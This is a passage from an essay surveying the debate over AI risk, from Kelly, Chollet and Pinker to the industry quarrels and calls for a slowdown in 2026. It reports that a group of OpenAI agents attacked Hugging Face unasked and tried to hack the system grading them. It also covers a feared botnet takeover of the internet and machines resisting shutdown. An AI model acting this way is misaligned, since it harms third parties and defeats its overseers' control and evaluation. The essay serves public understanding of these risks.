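Kelly mainly objected to picturing intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius higher up and AI going off the top. He asked how anyone would rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that there would be many kinds of AI, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

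Kelly is right that no one has found a single scale for animal minds. But people decide whether a squirrel's wood becomes a car park, even though squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are. Carlsmith's argument, for example, depends only on the abilities that bring power. Graves had similarly argued in reply to Cegłowski that the debate changes little if people stop using the phrase "general intelligence". Comparisons don't need a single scale either. If a system beats a person at every task on a list, it is ahead however the tasks are weighted.

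Kelly also noted that, 200 years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a company can own a crane, a lorry and a laser cutter, and an AI system can use specialised programs in the same way. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also found Kelly's case unconvincing and called it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence.

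Kelly's forecast that AI would have uneven abilities has held up well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, which puzzled OpenAI. Some gaps in ability are real but temporary. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had tripled the scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

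Kelly's forecast about growth has done worse. In 2017 he wrote that AIs were "not getting twice as smart every 3 years, or even every 10 years", and that only the resources going into them were growing exponentially. Ray Kurzweil had told him that each new level of ability requires exponentially more computing and complexity, much as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario. But the length of the tasks AIs can complete, as measured by METR, has since been doubling every few months. Kelly could answer that task length isn't intelligence and that companies were also spending far more.

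Kelly ended his essay by admitting he could be wrong. He considered superhuman AI a remote threat that deserved some attention, like an asteroid strike, and he agreed with people who wanted to build friendly AI. He still rejects both extremes, and Gilman introduced a September 2026 conversation with him as partly about why he believes in neither heaven nor hell. Later that month, according to Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026), he told an audience in China that within five years 99% of AIs might never deal with a human and would instead trade and negotiate with one another. That would fit his forecast of many different AIs, but it would also give people fewer chances to notice one misbehaving.

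### Chollet and the no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet published "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in late 2017. Yudkowsky replied to it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he gave Chollet's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

Chollet argued that a mind cannot be separated from its body, its upbringing and its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child who grows up in the wild never learns to speak. Improving an AI's "brain" would therefore achieve little by itself, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

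He also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. For example, if all eight possible results of three coin flips are equally likely, a person who has seen two heads can't predict the third flip, because heads-heads-tails is as likely as heads-heads-heads.

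Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but argued that it didn't matter, because the real world has patterns. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably land heads again. He used a rule associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that, before any flips, every bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After two heads and no tails, it is 3/4. The table compares this rule with one that always gives 73%.

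| Coin's true chance of heads | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule after 200 typical flips |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 72.8% |
| 7% | 73% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |

Laplace's rule is nearly right about all three coins, while the fixed rule is right about one. But Laplace's rule would miss a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would spot, so a method can be more general than another without being able to solve everything. Yudkowsky argued that humans are general enough to have changed the world. For example, humans have walked on the Moon even though they didn't evolve to do so, and octopuses have not.

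Chollet thought that if intelligence brought great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could see that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets and wrongly conclude that no human could reach the Moon.

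Chollet had already argued that people owe their power to civilisation, and that no single mind could outdo the billions who built it. Yudkowsky cited Garry Kasparov's win in an online chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together. The game shows that many minds can work together badly, but chess needs no factories or laboratories, so it is a weak guide to building a better AI.

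### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's best argument was that self-improvement is nothing new. Scientists use what they discover to make better instruments and discover more, and science may be the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Yet in his view it advances at a roughly constant pace, even as its resources grow. He thought physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Each discovery makes the next one harder, researchers need longer training, and their fields become narrower.

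Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy, a problem he did not expect a single AI to have. He gave little argument for this. If discoveries themselves are getting harder to make, an AI would face the same difficulty.

His better answer to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially was that the world economy has. But an economy that doubles every 25 years is growing exponentially without exploding. The example refutes Chollet's general rule but doesn't show whether AI would grow faster than the economy has.

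### Chollet's tests

Chollet has since devised the ARC-AGI tests to try to measure how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, using visual puzzles that the system has never seen. As The Decoder explains, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. Ranking systems this way means accepting that some problem-solvers are more general than others, which was Yudkowsky's point.

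In 2025 the leading language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI test, and GPT-4.5 scored 0%. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". But in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that a system that passed the much easier first version had shown some ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

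The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition then rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, has puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so players have to work these out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with different software connecting it to the games.

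Those scores came from the same model, so the difference between them supports Chollet's claim that ability depends on surroundings. The 2026 competition entries also improved partly by adapting during the test, which fits his doubts about pretraining. But ARC-AGI-3 was only a few months old when the model reached 99.9%, so unsuitable surroundings did not hold it back for long. Chollet's 2017 description of AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as Go or labelling images, no longer fits.

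François Chollet's research lab, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves through experience and speeds up science, The Decoder reports. This is consistent with his 2017 essay, which accepted that AI would help to improve AI but denied that this would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Waiting for experiments

Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that people have to watch cells age to learn how they age, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but he pointed out that they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and somebody has to check them against reality.

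Yudkowsky agreed that learning about the world takes some experience, but denied that it must take a lot. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might make progress only 50 times faster, partly because they would still have to wait for their computers.

That guess makes an assumption about how much of a project researchers spend waiting for experiments. If that share is w, and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster while waiting takes as long as before, the project takes w + (1 − w)/1,000 of its original time.

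| Share of time spent waiting (w) | How many times faster the project goes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 2% | 48 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

Yudkowsky's guess therefore implies that researchers spend about 2% of their time waiting. If they spend half of it waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. The share can change, because faster thinkers would choose smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky noted, and could run many at once with enough chips. It also differs between fields. Mathematicians hardly wait for experiments, which may help explain why many of AI's most striking results by 2026 were in mathematics.

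This objection still applies to a very sudden takeoff, especially one that needs new drugs, materials or chip factories. It applies less to AI that seeks power by hacking computers or persuading people, since neither requires slow laboratory experiments.

Ramez Naam, who had listed sceptical researchers in 2015, gave the newest version of the case in September 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself and had become superintelligent in some narrow areas. But he argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure matches r in the earlier model, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and reinvestment would add at most a quarter to the first gain.

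Naam wrote before METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, and he warned that he could be wrong, because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, was undecided about an explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way. If Smith is right, Naam's objection means people have more time to prepare, but it doesn't rebut the claims about goals and power.

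## Quarrels among technology executives

Cegłowski had feared that people who expected a superintelligence would try to build it first so that they could control it. Some had already started. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of AI researchers founded OpenAI, partly because Musk did not trust Google's co-founder Larry Page with the technology.

### Musk and Page

Musk and Page had been close friends, and Musk has described staying at Page's house in Palo Alto and arguing about AI late into the night. Page saw digital minds as the next step in evolution and thought people should let them develop freely. Musk wanted to make sure humanity survived. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who treats other beings as inferior merely because of what kind of being they are.

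Accounts differ on when this happened. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, while a December 2023 *New York Times* history places it at his 2015 birthday party. They may have argued more than once. Musk is not the only source for the story, since the physicist Max Tegmark heard them debate the question at a party and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

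The word "speciesist" comes from the animal-rights movement, where philosophers such as Peter Singer argued that suffering matters regardless of species. Page extended the idea to machines, and that part of his argument is reasonable. If a computer had experiences like a person's, the fact that it runs on silicon would be a poor reason to ignore them. But it doesn't follow that people should let machines replace them. Someone who thinks strangers matter as much as her own children can still object if the strangers try to kill the children.

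Page also assumed that the machines would deserve to inherit the future. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a very capable machine might have no goal except making paperclips, and it might have no experiences at all. If such machines replaced humanity, what Page valued would be lost too. He and Musk disagreed about whether the end of humanity would be a catastrophe if something good enough came after it, whereas most debates about AI risk concern whether a catastrophe will happen. Tests of what AI can do will not settle their disagreement.

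### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in January 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable purpose.

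When the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, Musk testified that his arguments with Page had led him to help found OpenAI. As the plaintiff, he had a reason to stress his concern for safety, but Altman's email supports him on the main point, that the founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Altman sent the email a month before Musk's 2015 birthday, so if the *New York Times* has the right year, the argument at the party cannot have started the project, though earlier ones may have. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't show whose account of OpenAI's early years is right.

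The fear of one person controlling AI soon divided OpenAI's founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that the organisation existed to avoid a dictatorship by whoever built human-level AI first. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would become that dictator, and Sutskever argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become one. Musk left the board in February 2018.

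In 2017 Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body akin to NATO. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, the year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all distrusted an existing laboratory, and each new company added another competitor.

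### Zuckerberg and Ma

Musk told a meeting of US state governors on 15 July 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster, because afterwards would be too late. Eight days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such warnings "pretty irresponsible" when asked about them in a live video. He said AI would prevent car accidents and diagnose diseases, so people who wanted to slow it down were arguing against saving lives. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

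Zuckerberg's argument deserved a better answer. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 0.015% of a population of 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a law that delayed it by a year would on average save more lives than it lost, counting only people now alive, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. But the extra year might not lower the risk at all, and in 2017 hardly anybody could say how they would use it. Safer cars also don't require superintelligence, so a law could restrict superintelligence and still allow them.

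Zuckerberg later moved some way towards Musk's view. In July 2025, while spending billions of dollars to build superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that his company would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

Musk had a friendlier but less useful conversation with Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. Ma said he was not worried, because people had invented computers and no computer had invented a person. He thought computers might be clever but people were wiser, because they learned from experience. Musk called this "famous last words". People have written chess programs that easily beat them, so an inventor need not be better than the invention. Ma's claim that people will stay in control is harder to dismiss, since they already control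 machines much stronger and faster than themselves. But those machines do not make plans, and neither man discussed whether an AI that does would be different.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he predicted that AI would give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He considered it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people. He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and argued that evolution had not shaped it to fight for survival and that it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also complained that people who feared AI could not name a test that would prove them wrong.

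Patel replied that month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, disputing the assurance that people control AI because developers train these systems without understanding much of what happens inside them. As for the toaster comparison, Omohundro's example of a chess robot illustrates that a machine need not be alive to resist being unplugged.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were not trying to kill anyone, but ordinary tools don't behave this way.

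Andreessen's argument about motives has held up better. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they could profit from selling alcohol illegally. He thought AI had both groups too, with Baptists who sincerely feared it and bootleggers who were chief executives seeking regulation to protect them from competitors. The comparison is a good reason to check who gains from a proposed law, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary, since bootleggers would profit from a ban whether or not alcohol was harmful. Andreessen also had money at stake, because the start-ups his firm had invested in would have to obey the rules.

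### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

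Four days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

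Amodei proposed that outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such an agreement difficult. After that, he wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models.

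He also said he had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023 because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had systems worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the question Musk left open in 2017 of what anyone would do with more time.

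Altman agreed the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI was a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The three men had competed with one another for years, and Musk had taken Altman to court that spring.

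### Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed both suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and requiring government approval for new models. He thought that market pressure and product liability law, which lets people sue over harmful products, already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

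Liability works well for a harm that a company can survive and pay for, but it gives much weaker protection against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue or collect. Sacks also told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had illegally coordinated and might have harmed their paying subscribers. A court may reject the claim, but the companies had reason to worry about such a suit.

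On 13 September President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and the next day he called an AI takeover a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him arguing that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

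Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His question conflicts with Sacks's theory, since Anthropic and OpenAI cannot be seeking regulation in order to get rich if it would ruin them. Neither man addressed Amodei's evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

### Hype or regulatory capture?

People who doubt the executives' sincerity offer several explanations for the warnings. One is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be useful for ordinary work. Another is that they draw attention away from present harms. The most popular is that the companies want regulatory capture, in which regulators write or enforce rules for the benefit of the firms they regulate.

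The conservative columnist Erick Erickson accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argued that audits cost a similar amount whatever a company's size, while liability grows with the harm a company does, and that Amodei had called for audits in his essay without mentioning liability. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. Erickson also noted that investors in Anthropic fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. He says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column. It contains mistakes, such as the claim that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led.

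Supporters of regulation had doubts too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself. The leading company loses least if everyone slows down together. Amodei himself said an advantage of coordination was that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

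Alexander replied in October that all these stories are false. He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing surveys of mostly academic researchers and the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. People who resign also often do so at a personal loss. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, the best-known unworried AI scientist, runs a $3 billion AI company, so an argument from financial interest would also count against the sceptics.

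Alexander's second argument is that Amodei and Altman voiced these fears before their companies existed. On 27 October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic was founded, Amodei discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity, and the record runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast he was already worried about an arms race and hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Alexander's third argument is that a plot like this would be incredibly stupid. The events of September support this, since the companies' warnings led to a lawsuit, a hostile president and a fall in share prices.

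This is strong evidence that the executives did not invent the fear to sell AI. It doesn't show that they chose the best policies, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company. Any evidence of regulatory capture would be in the details of what they ask for. In October a draft bill by Anthropic circulated in Congress, and Sacks objected that its threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁵ computing operations during training, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill was too weak.

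Amodei's later proposals would restrict Anthropic more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles for legislation from November, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the essay Mowshowitz discusses, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. That is a fair reason not to treat anyone's p(doom) as fixed, but a careful company controls only its own share of the risk.

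### Lobbying on both sides

Each camp has accused the other of running a paid campaign, and each has some evidence. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult", linking them to the "woke left" and questioning METR's independence. Each became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people with ties to the White House, industry-backed political groups or Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups.

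Johnston accepts that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and he found many hostile posts from people with no known links to the industry. A search for hostile posts would find them whether or not anyone had coordinated them, and ordinary disagreement would also produce a sudden rise in such posts after a famous resignation. His data show that the industry's allies helped to spread the backlash, but not that they coordinated it.

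Coxon's resignation also divided people who thought the danger was real. Some wanted other worried employees to quit and warn the public, a policy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Alexander opposed it because he wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

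Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan amounts to the same plan as the openly nationalist case for winning the race. In both, the builders assume they are the good side and conclude that they should go faster. Altman reasoned similarly about Google in 2015. Alexander's plan makes more sense if worried employees can slow a company down from the inside, but Hedley's experience at OpenAI is not encouraging.

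## Steven Pinker, Melanie Mitchell and the cognitive scientists' objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker answered Lanier's Edge essay in 2014, attacked predictions of AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and debated them with Scott Alexander in autumn 2026. He studies how the mind does particular things, such as forming the past tense of verbs, and like Kelly and Chollet he distrusts talk of intelligence in general. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how people and machines make analogies, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who took his doctorate under Pinker, are also sceptics. But Mitchell disagrees with Pinker on a central point, and Marcus has doubts about current AI but still demands strict regulation.

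### Pinker's four arguments

Pinker's first argument, in *Enlightenment Now*, is that intelligence is a contraption with many parts, each suited to certain problems. A computer can recognise faces without being able to charm a mate. He concludes that there is no single quantity that rises from mice to Einstein to a machine and gives whoever has most of it power over everything. He also argues, as Kelly did, that thinking can't replace gathering evidence, so a brilliant machine would still have to wait for experiments.

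Pinker's second argument is that people who fear AI confuse being smart with wanting something. In his view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and the goals come from elsewhere. Human goals come from natural selection, a competition in which our ancestors gained by dominating rivals and collecting resources, but nobody has to give a machine those desires. In a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that intelligence and a will to power "just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". On Edge he had complained that AI dystopias project an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence, and he later joked that evolution had already produced an advanced intelligence with no urge to conquer, namely women.

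Bostrom could accept most of this, because Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, the machine need not want power, but it need not want anything good either. Claim 4 is also about power as a means to other goals. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot that did not evolve and has no pride would still resist being unplugged. Pinker's argument works well against the idea that a machine would enjoy ruling, but it has little force against Omohundro's argument.

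Pinker's third argument, a reply to such examples, is that nobody would build that robot. He expects AI to develop like other technologies, in small steps, with tests before release and repairs afterwards. He argues that the paperclip maximiser story requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also requires a machine that can rearrange matter at will but can't work out what its makers meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals part of intelligence, so he calls a system that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid".

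The standard reply to Pinker's point about the machine is that it could understand what its makers meant and still not act on it, like Carlsmith's program built to lose at chess. His point about people is harder to answer because it is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. Pinker generally trusts institutions to turn selfish interests to everyone's benefit, a theme of *Enlightenment Now* that came up again in his 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea That Ideas Change History*.

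The fourth argument is that warnings of doom do harm, because people who expect the end may stop trying to prevent it. Pinker's evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim, so people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The philosopher Émile Torres objected, in *A detailed critique of one section*, that the phrase "drumbeat of doom" was misleading, since writers on extinction often give reasons for hope.

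The survey is also weak support for Pinker. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who published it, reported that about half of respondents agreed with the grim statement, so the pessimists may not have differed much from everybody else. Almost 80% agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future. A survey taken once also can't show whether hearing warnings made anybody give up. Some people on Torres's side of the argument were friendlier to Pinker. One commenter on *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* thought he was mostly on their side and would be open to a more balanced discussion.

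### Russell's replies, 2019–2020

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. Pinker uses the remark to suggest that safety is an ordinary part of engineering. Russell meant that AI research ought to treat safety the same way, and he didn't think it did yet.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell pointed out that a culture of safety had not prevented the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He argued that when such a culture works, it is because people point out how things could fail. This is a good reply to the fourth argument as well as the third, since Pinker can't count on engineers to notice dangers while discouraging people from talking about them.

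Russell also argued that the badly designed machine was not imaginary, because researchers normally wrote down an objective and built a system to maximise it. In one of his examples, people ask a machine for a quick way to make the oceans less acidic, and it chooses a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. He proposed building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to ask.

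An AI system that is unsure whether its plan is good can serve its owners better by letting them stop it. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the system goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and the owners switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A system that was certain its plan was good would expect 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that the owners can recognise a bad plan, which is doubtful if the system is much cleverer than they are.

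Pinker and Russell discussed these questions in June 2020 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. They largely agreed on what a good machine would look like, since both thought it foolish to give a powerful system one fixed goal. Pinker therefore expected that engineers wouldn't do it, but Russell thought companies already had. His usual example was social media, where programs choose what people see to get more clicks, and can get more by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to predict. Researchers still dispute how much these programs change users, but companies gave them to billions of people before anyone knew their effects, which doesn't fit Pinker's picture of careful testing.

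### Aaronson and GPT-3, 2022

In June 2022 Alexander and Marcus were arguing over whether language models like OpenAI's GPT-3 would keep improving as companies made them larger. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just agreed to spend a year on safety research at OpenAI, debated the question with Pinker by email and on Aaronson's blog. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) wrote that Pinker, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

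Pinker's most useful contribution was to separate the question of whether people think and speak the way a language model does from the question of whether engineers can reach humanlike AI by making such models bigger. If they can't, they will have to add different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a way of reasoning from one statement to the next. A model that can't do something people do easily is a poor theory of the human mind. The failure may also suggest that the model lacks some mechanism, but a bigger model might succeed.

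Pinker's work on verbs helps explain why he looks for mechanisms, as a sympathetic blogger suggested in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022). In Pinker's account, English speakers form the past tense using two abilities, a rule that turns "walk" into "walked" and a memory that stores "sang". After years of showing that such a small skill has separate parts, he would naturally doubt that all skills together make up a single ability.

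Pinker also still described the worry about AI, as he had in 2014, as a fear that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a self-described huge fan of Pinker's books, was sad that he had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew the instrumental convergence argument. Another reader brought up the podcast with Russell.

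Aaronson didn't share the fears of the people Pinker was criticising, but he was more impressed than Pinker by what AI could do. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he refused to go down with the "sinking ship" of saying that AI will never do this or that, and thought that a machine that writes like a middling human already changes the world. He did not accept Yudkowsky's scenario, partly because he doubted that the orthogonality thesis was a good guide to what very capable minds would be like in practice. He was therefore less convinced than Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate.

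### The letters of autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or sharing posts that said, that people feared AI because they were male, were paranoid or lived unconventional lives. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks staged debates are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios, including the paperclip maximiser, are "preposterous". He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking the person who holds it.

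The letter then set out four arguments, the first about intelligence. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people to smart people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that his own case does not depend on anything so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good argument that this will happen at any particular point, such as just below the human level. This shifts the burden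 of proof to Pinker but doesn't quite prove that AI will surpass humans, because a series can keep rising forever and stay below a limit. Alexander's stronger evidence is that AI had already surpassed people at some very hard tasks, as when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November and opens with the ending of "AI 2027" in which nearly everyone dies. Pinker noted that "AI 2027" had given 2027, then six weeks away, as the most likely year, and that its median dates were somewhat later. In the story, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 and the killing happens in 2030, though readers could easily take Pinker's account to mean that Alexander expected extinction in 2027.

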